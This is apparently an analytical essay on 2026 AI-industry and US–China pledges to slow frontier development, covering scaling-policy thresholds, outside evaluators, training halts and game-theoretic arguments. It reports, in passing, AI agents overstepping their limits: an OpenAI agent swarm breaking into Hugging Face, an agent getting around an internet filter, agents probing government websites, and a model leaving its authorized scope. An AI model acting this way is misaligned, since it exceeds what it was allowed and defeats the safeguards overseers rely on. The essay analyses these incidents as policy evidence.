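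Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI assistance only offsets a slowdown in progress from other sources, keeping the overall pace constant. This holds even if AI is doing a great deal of the work. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas a steady pace may simply continue. That reasoning is defensible, but it means the duties toward competitors begin later than they would if Anthropic counted AI's contribution alone.

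### The threshold in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive drafts of the company's share prospectus and finds that on November 2 it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both judgments can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is going.

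The filing also shows how much the policy leaves to interpretation. Appendix A refers to a highly capable model that Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop". According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or when it expected them, and was still "evaluating the implications". If the models are imminent, the appendix requires a strong safety case before Anthropic proceeds when no rival is close behind, but nothing further when a careless rival is equally close.

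METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already examined the capability question, with access to confidential data, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Ajeya Cotra of METR disagreed, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as writing that "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have happened already.

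UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic is considering another change to the policy, this one meant to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

### Who decides that Anthropic has no lead

METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration because Anthropic opened its records, but estimating Anthropic's lead would also require access to its competitors' records. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, make the final decision, joined by the board and the trust when the comparison with rivals matters greatly. External reviewers may publicly criticize the reasoning but cannot overrule the decision. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its best judgment.

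Critics object that Anthropic has a financial incentive to judge the race as close. It may have to delay a very valuable product if it concludes that it has a clear lead, but not if it concludes that the race is close and one rival's safeguards are doubtful. Even an honest executive could reach the second conclusion nearly every time, because labs keep their best models secret and some lab's safety case will always have gaps. Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He points out that Anthropic can change its contents at any time, so relying on it requires trusting the company.

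That is slightly too harsh on the text, which does require Anthropic to delay in two situations. He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance will largely have failed if Anthropic is in the lead and does not follow the rules it recommends to everyone. On paper, the appendix requires roughly that when the lead is clear. But the objection about the judge stands, and the uneven standards of proof make it worse. When evidence about rivals is missing, neither duty to delay applies. Anthropic could instead have required itself to delay unless it could show that a reckless competitor was close, so that the same uncertainty would have favored waiting.

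### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise is narrower than the version the Stop the AI Race organizers cite, because a rival that is ahead must also share OpenAI's values and take safety seriously, and OpenAI would judge whether it does.

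In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements in response to a less careful competitor. It must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, but outsiders would at least know that it had used the clause.

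Google DeepMind left itself more discretion than OpenAI did. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones. OpenAI has to point to a specific release by a rival, whereas Google DeepMind could cite the mere absence of similar rules elsewhere. This is close to Hassabis's answer at Davos, but the reasoning is less persuasive for safeguards, because a company that secures its own model against theft or misuse does some good even if other companies don't.

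### Stopping together and loosening together

If a developer promises to loosen its restrictions when rivals loosen theirs, rivals who hold back get only the status quo, so the promise can influence them only as a threat, if at all. A promise to stop if rivals stop also offers them a joint halt in return for restraint.

The threat can sometimes work. Suppose a rival scores 4 if everyone keeps strict safeguards, 5 if it alone drops them and moves faster, and 2 if everyone drops them. If OpenAI stays strict whatever happens, the rival gains by dropping its safeguards. If the rival expects OpenAI to follow quickly, it does better to stay strict, because dropping them would get it 2 instead of 4. But a rival that sees little danger in weak safeguards might put the outcome where everyone drops them at 4.5, and it would then drop its own anyway. The companies most likely to drop their safeguards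 are therefore the hardest to deter this way, because they see the least danger in doing so.

Loosening can also spread. One company relaxes because of a careless rival, a second relaxes because the first has, and each can truthfully say that it was responding to someone else. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can loosen in response, while Google DeepMind's sentence sets no such limit. OpenAI's limit also weakens the threat, since the careless rival keeps part of its advantage.

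The charter's promise would affect rivals differently again, because OpenAI would stop while the other project carried on. This rewards a rival for being both ahead and careful. A rival that believed the promise could spend more time on safety near the end, expecting OpenAI to help it rather than try to overtake it. But it would have to trust OpenAI to admit that someone else was close to success and could be trusted with it.

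Anthropic's appendix mostly covers when the company must become stricter. If every close competitor becomes more careful, Anthropic must match them. This gives rivals a reason to publish good safety arguments, because they could hold Anthropic to the same standard by acting together, though no single rival could do so alone.

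## What the companies did after saying they would slow down together, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading American labs said publicly that AI development should slow down, or might have to. OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own work for weeks at a time, but they did so separately and for different reasons. Limits on pace that would have bound everyone remained a proposal.

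### The employees' letter and Hassabis's standards body

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

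In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this wording was a strength, because people could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come. The wording also limits what a signature proves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

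Support was also uneven. In a count that thezvi reproduces, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed at a much higher rate. Musk's xAI was missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic joined employees in endorsing the letter, and Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the same need. Neither company said when it would slow down, what would trigger the slowdown, or how large it would be.

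In a comment published with the letter, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. He also wrote that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The government had the power to hold models back. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls.

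That month, Hassabis came closer to a mechanism by proposing a US-led standards body that could slow the industry if needed. Constantin compared it to FINRA, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Each company would no longer have to guess whether the others would stop, because the body's decision would cover them all. But the companies would first have to accept its authority, or a government would have to impose it.

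### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies should improve their models more slowly. He had thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

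Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

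His plan had three steps, and Anthropic took on only the first by itself:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once and called on governments to require it of others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This depends on the other companies and, for some forms of coordination, on government support.
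- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This is a smaller promise than the temporary pause in Anthropic's June pledge, and harder to check. An evaluator can see whether a training run has stopped, but can only tell whether progress has slowed by estimating how fast it would otherwise have gone.

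Altman agreed within days that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also take the first step. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautioned that neither reply endorsed the full plan. Hassabis also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed instead to Meta's decision to hold back its Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The executive least interested in a joint slowdown had therefore also delayed a model alone, which is a reason not to rely on conditional pledges to predict who will act.

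### The antitrust argument

Amodei had a legal reason to leave the limits on pace for a later step. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a pact to delay better models could look like one. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, citing the Associated Press, reported that he wanted the US government to consider waivers so that American AI companies could coordinate on safety standards.

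The difficulty is real for a negotiated limit, such as an agreement between four companies to train nothing larger than a certain size before June. It does not explain why a company cannot postpone its own training run, or announce that it has done so and invite others to follow. Altman himself has said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. For example, his promise on evaluators matched a rival's public commitment within days, without a waiver.

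### What became of the evaluator promise

Amodei described the evaluators as the key to verifying any pacing commitment. A company that cannot show its records to competitors can still show them to an outsider who is not allowed to publish the secrets in them.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

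Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8. A week later, it gave office space, company hardware and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its risk report. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to them. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

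Other evaluators got less access. Anthropic has three levels of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest, where evaluators work on a narrow question and need approval to publish. Anthropic also wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but Anthropic still chooses which evaluators get access.

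Tom's Hardware also reported that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators. In early December thezvi called the commitment excellent but judged that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the labs were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee. That seems fair to Anthropic, which did most of what it promised within five weeks. It may be generous to OpenAI, since matching a promise is much easier than matching the access, which takes months of negotiation.

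To prevent leaks, the companies considered barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would make the evaluators less useful for a joint slowdown. Separate teams could still confirm that each lab was keeping its word, but no single team could compare the labs' progress, and that comparison is needed to settle whether Anthropic has the "significant lead" that its scaling policy refers to.

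CNA observed that AI companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. The use of outside evaluators, which Anthropic adopted alone and OpenAI promised to copy, was therefore the part of the plan that slowed them least.

### The halts

Both companies stopped some work that mattered to them. OpenAI described its August halts in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's September halt in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model's release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Several of the halts concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards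 for good results. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text and other data.

| Company | What it stopped | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, until August 28 for the second | Followed the Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic, announced August 31 | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Followed less severe incidents with its own models |
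| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until confident that it had better safeguards | An agent in training got around an internet filter on September 20 |
| OpenAI, reported September 28 | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei |

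The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's September halt to incidents over the summer in which the company's agents had probed US government websites. Either way, OpenAI was responding to what its own systems had done. No rival publicly matched any of these halts. Partial training halts at OpenAI and Anthropic probably overlapped in August, but each company was dealing with its own problems.

The halts are evidence against the claim in Axios that no single lab can risk stopping on its own. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools, and it did not ask Anthropic or Google to do the same. A leading lab can evidently survive a delay of weeks, but nobody has tested one of six months.

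These halts are much weaker evidence that the companies would join a long halt if their rivals did. A lab whose agents attack other companies has ordinary reasons to stop, such as legal liability and the danger to its own systems, and it can resume once it has fixed the fault. The halts resemble Shah's version of a conditional pause, so the labs could act without waiting for rivals.

OpenAI's September halt also gave its rivals a chance to propose a joint one. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. When OpenAI, his main competitor, stopped a large part of its work, Anthropic could have offered to delay its next training run for as long as the halt lasted, with METR checking that it did. Anthropic made no such offer in public. OpenAI tied the end of its halt to its own safeguards and asked nothing of other companies.

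### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He also announced several measures Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law.

The largest step was Anthropic's delay to pretraining. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Anthropic would extend the delay if it needed more time. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account, adds that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better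 at detecting misuse.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. If the gap between American labs is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The delay was the biggest voluntary sacrifice in his essay, and he could not attribute it to an incident. But he revealed it after it had begun, so rivals could not match it from the start. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Those releases are weak evidence of how Google would have answered an open offer, since it had not received one.

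Anthropic adopted a shorter version of the speed limit by itself while waiting for others to accept the full one. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a much more capable new model may help improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and exempted safety research. That is between about a sixth and a quarter of the delay it thinks everyone should accept.

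Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes six more generations of Claude come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point when Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits would then delay that point by 84 days. He assumes no progress happens during the waits, which is generous because older models could keep helping with research.

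Under the same assumptions, the waiting period that Amodei wants from Congress would come to 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. That falls within the extra year or two he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. By this rough measure, the voluntary wait provides less than a quarter of the minimum he considered valuable, and the rest depends on a law.

He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", which is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's June pledge. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Only the first would disappear if every developer stopped. If the other two are enough to make a pause undesirable, Anthropic would not want one even if all its rivals agreed, and its pledge would be empty.

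The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant only a long or indefinite pause, since the June pledge was to slow down or pause temporarily. thezvi wants him to settle this by saying whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei did promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out in time.

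### Offer or excuse?

On the favorable reading, the public statements had some of the effect campaigners hoped for. Amodei acted first on outside evaluators, Altman promised to follow, and in late September Anthropic and other companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic then delayed a major training run. A company that wanted only an excuse to keep going would have had little reason to let METR's staff into its offices, where they might find something embarrassing.

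On the unfavorable reading, the pledges excused continued development, because slowing down remained conditional. Neither company accepted a lasting limit on the pace of its research, and both went on building more capable models. According to Știrile ProTV, Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies must either stop and let less conscientious rivals take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. An employee who believes those are the only choices will not press for a three-month delay, although, judging by the halts of 2026, the company might survive one.

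Financial interests complicate both readings. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Equal limits on all companies could help the leader keep its lead, and a reputation for caution may appeal to customers and investors. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before the second essay. Outlook India described a similar tension at xAI, which had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

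These motives explain the call for common limits better than they explain the six-week delay, in which Anthropic lost part of its lead and its rivals gave up nothing in return. They also fit Anthropic's reluctance to go further alone. But a sincere company afraid of being overtaken would behave in much the same way, so the share listing is not enough to show which reading is right.

An open offer would be more informative. Before its January restart, Anthropic could announce that it would wait another six weeks if OpenAI or Google postponed a comparable run, with evaluators at both companies to confirm the delay. The offer would require only one rival to agree instead of all of them, and it would have a date. Anthropic's lawyers might insist on government approval first, but the company could ask for that approval publicly, and a refusal would at least show who was preventing the delay.

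## Washington and Beijing: each government pointing to the other

Amodei left the hardest step of his plan to governments. By the end of November 2026, neither the United States nor China, the two that matter most, had publicly said it would slow advanced AI development if the other did. Yet each has pointed to the other when people proposed a slowdown. A government can use a rival as an excuse without making a pledge, and that excuse is harder to challenge than a company's conditional pause pledge because it contains no condition that anyone could try to meet.

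### Washington's two answers

On September 13, the day after Amodei's first essay, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He also wrote online that a "sick conspiracy" against AI pleased only China, according to *If they can't do it, step aside* in The Tribune. A day later he called the danger "a hoax", according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* in The Straits Times.

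Trump was giving two separate reasons to continue, and only the first depends on China. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to slow down even if every Chinese lab has stopped. On September 24, before meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is*. He cited no Chinese statement, although the Al Jazeera article *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both leaders had rebuffed calls to slow down. If Trump was right about China, the two countries are in what game theorists call deadlock, in which both sides prefer a joint race to a joint halt, so neither would be keeping the other from stopping.

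The administration's second answer was that worried companies were free to stop. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said on Fox News that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without being forced to, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that he would support a lab's decision to slow down, but that labs should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

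The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that Kratsios and Sacks are right about pauses of a few weeks. But Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the Chinese would "race ahead" if Americans paused all development. If every frontier developer in the United States took his advice to the labs, they would create the national pause he warned against. The advice is consistent with his warning only if some labs carry on, and those would tend to be the least worried ones. Sacks said that companies unable to make their products safe should step aside for others that can. But he rejects an approval process that would check which companies can, and prefers to rely on product liability, which mostly applies after harm has occurred.

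On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing", according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The same day he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said the United States was "leading by a lot". Reviews may make individual models safer, but they don't solve the problem that no company wants to slow down alone.

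### Beijing's answer

China's foreign ministry replied to Amodei on September 14. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, and called for the technology's "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether China would slow down, or on what terms. The state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector.

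Amodei had given Beijing grounds for suspicion by calling for a global slowdown in the same essay in which he asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China to preserve the American lead. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States were also restricting China's access to computing power. If the chip controls stayed in force during a joint halt, China could remain behind the United States until the halt ended.

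China's complaint predates Amodei's essay. In September 2025 a senior Chinese diplomat, Ma Zhaoxu, told the United Nations Security Council that AI must remain under human control. He also called for a "non-discriminatory environment for technological development" and for closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. Xi made both points in Washington a year later, saying that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and that AI must stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’*.

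The closest thing to a condition in these statements is an end to the chip controls, but it is a condition for cooperating rather than for stopping AI development. If Washington lifted the controls, Beijing would be under no commitment to slow down, and Chinese labs could train larger models. Washington could then cite their progress as a reason to speed up.

### Proposals for a joint halt, answered as if they were unilateral

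Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue in Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of the common confusion between a mutual pause and a unilateral one. A supporter proposes that the United States negotiate a transparent, enforceable agreement with China under which both would pause. The opponent replies, "We can't unilaterally pause AI!" The supporter suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse, or sign and cheat, or that the world might lose the benefits of AI. The opponent ignores them and keeps repeating that China would race ahead while America paused. Alexander also quotes leading advocates of a pause to show that they want an international one. One of them, David Krueger, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

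In his warning on CBS News, Sacks likewise describes Americans pausing while the Chinese continue. He may well be right that China would carry on in that case, but that doesn't mean it would reject an agreement that bound both sides.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would race ahead if its rival stopped, but would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Each should therefore accept an agreement that both could enforce. Even if Sacks is right about a unilateral American pause, China might still agree to a joint one with good enough verification. Unless Washington proposes such a pause, it can keep citing a Chinese refusal that it has only assumed.

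Alexander exaggerates slightly when he says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, without mentioning what China would have to do. Her opponents can fairly ask about China.

After readers accused him of attacking a straw man, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that good objections to a pause exist and deserve debate. He said he had tried to make this clear in the dialogue, and complained that real debates seldom reach those objections. Washington could fairly easily test whether China would refuse, by making an offer and stopping nothing until Beijing accepted. The possibility that China would cheat is the harder objection, because Washington would learn little about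 it from making an offer.

### Would China refuse?

In an essay published before the September summit, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, gave a good reason to expect China to refuse. American labs think AI may soon start rapidly improving itself. Chinese labs also work on self-improvement, but they think that point is far off because they have less computing power and have progressed more slowly. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They concentrate on securing supplies and spreading AI through the economy, and their regulations mostly deal with things like deepfakes, political speech and dependence on chatbots. Chan asks why China would slow down to avoid a crisis it does not expect soon, when its companies are trying to catch up.

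The supporter in Alexander's dialogue argues that China has a stronger incentive to pause than the United States because it is losing the race. Simple algebra supports this. It uses W (the value of winning), D (the loss if the AI escapes control) and q (the chance of escape) from the background section, and assumes that losing the race to a controlled AI is worth −W and a joint halt is worth 0.

A country with a 30% chance of winning then gets (1 − q)(0.3W − 0.7W) − qD from racing, or −0.4(1 − q)W − qD. This is negative even if the country sees no danger of losing control (q = 0), so it would still gain from a joint halt. Its rival, with a 70% chance of winning, gets 0.4(1 − q)W − qD. If D equals W, the rival gains from a halt only when q is above about 29%. If D is nine times W, the threshold is about 4%.

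So on these numbers the country that is behind should be easier to persuade. The weak point is the assumption that the loser suffers a loss of W, which makes sense only if the first country to build very powerful AI gains a decisive advantage. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers do not expect this to happen soon. If they think that being behind mostly means selling less software for a few years, a halt would reduce their growth and spare them little harm. The argument that stopping is in China's interest therefore depends on its policymakers holding roughly the belief that Chan says they lack.

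That belief may be gaining ground. Chan reports that Xi mentioned "loss of control" in July, and that a senior cybersecurity official later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing American incidents. Chinese state media also covered the attack on Hugging Face widely. Chan calls these signs limited and sensibly suggests that the two governments explain to each other how they see the risks before debating a global slowdown. "They would not stop" is a guess about a position that may be changing, and Washington could help change it by sharing what it knows about the incidents.

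### How long the United States could slow down without China

Trump treats America's lead as a reason not to slow down, while Sacks worries that China would overtake the United States if it did. Both a large lead and a small one can therefore be used to justify continuing. But if the United States does have a large lead, it can give up some of it and still be ahead.

Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that an American slowdown of about a month would not risk handing the lead to China, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to coordinate. A reply under his post roughly measures the gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, 2026, scored 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that score on April 23, six months earlier. That gap is at the low end of Amodei's estimate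 of six to 12 months. Chan describes a smaller gap, writing that the best Chinese models are nearly as powerful as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

If the United States had a six-month lead, it could halt completely for one month and still be five months ahead, even if China continued at full speed. Working at half speed for two months would have the same effect. The lead could shrink by less if Chinese labs are learning from American models. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "distillation", training one model on the outputs of another. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to learn from during an American slowdown, so they might slow down as well.

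This argument has limits. The index compares released models, so the gap between unreleased ones could be larger or smaller. A month of lead used now is also unavailable later, when it may be more useful by the logic of the surgical pause. Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety work, far more than six months. China is therefore a serious obstacle to a long American halt, but it is a poor reason to refuse a one-month slowdown, which Washington could arrange without Beijing's agreement.

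### What the dialogue has produced

The United States and China agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were in the lead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

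On September 25, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue would cover risks and benefits and hold its next meeting by November. The two sides would also set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry had confirmed both plans. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

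More than six weeks later, Bessent still said the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included the new agreement. It is less clear whether officials also held the separate session due by November.

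At the same summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington had tightened its technology restrictions days earlier, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

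None of the measures announced so far would limit how fast either country develops AI. In his September essay, as summarized in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest. The easiest was a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by mandatory tests before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a limit on the overall pace of development or even a pause. Exchanging testing methods is a step toward mandatory testing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to test. Neither government has publicly proposed a speed limit or a pause to the other.

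The incident channel could still make such a proposal easier to judge. If each government reports its own accidents promptly, the other will have some evidence about whether to trust it on other matters. Chinese officials have already cited American incidents when warning about loss of control, so detailed reports from Washington might give Beijing more reason to want a slowdown.

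## Whether being willing to stop if others stop reduces responsibility for building

Developers and governments that keep building because their rivals do usually claim that stopping alone would make nobody safer, and that they are therefore not to blame for continuing. One can accept the first claim, which is factual, and still reject the second, which is moral.

"Not to blame" can also mean either excused or justified. On the classical understanding, as Bruno calls it in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, a person with a full excuse did something wrong but was not at fault, while a person with a justification did nothing wrong. Bruno disputes this distinction because he thinks ignorance, duress and compulsion can affect whether an act was wrong in the first place. It is still useful here because a developer with a justification can carry on indefinitely, while a developer with only an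 excuse is doing something wrong and ought to be trying to stop.

### Must a careful developer stop alone?

In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* on LessWrong. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that a company, employee or country that takes the danger seriously must stop regardless of what it expects others to do. Under the definition quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, employees must quit even if they work on safety and think their company is morally better than its competitors, and a safety-minded United States must restrict AI even if it expects China to keep racing.

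Alexander favors a worldwide pause, which he calls plan A. He groups the alternatives together as plan C, in which the developers most concerned about safety try to stay ahead and use their lead to make powerful AI safe. In Mowshowitz's summary, his argument is roughly this:

1. A worldwide pause would be best, but it probably won't happen.
2. Without one, much of humanity's chance of survival depends on plan C.
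3. If the careful developers stopped and their best people quit, plan C would fail while the others raced on.
4. Stopping alone does not make a worldwide pause more likely, and may make it less likely.
5. So careful developers and their employees have no duty to stop regardless of what others do.

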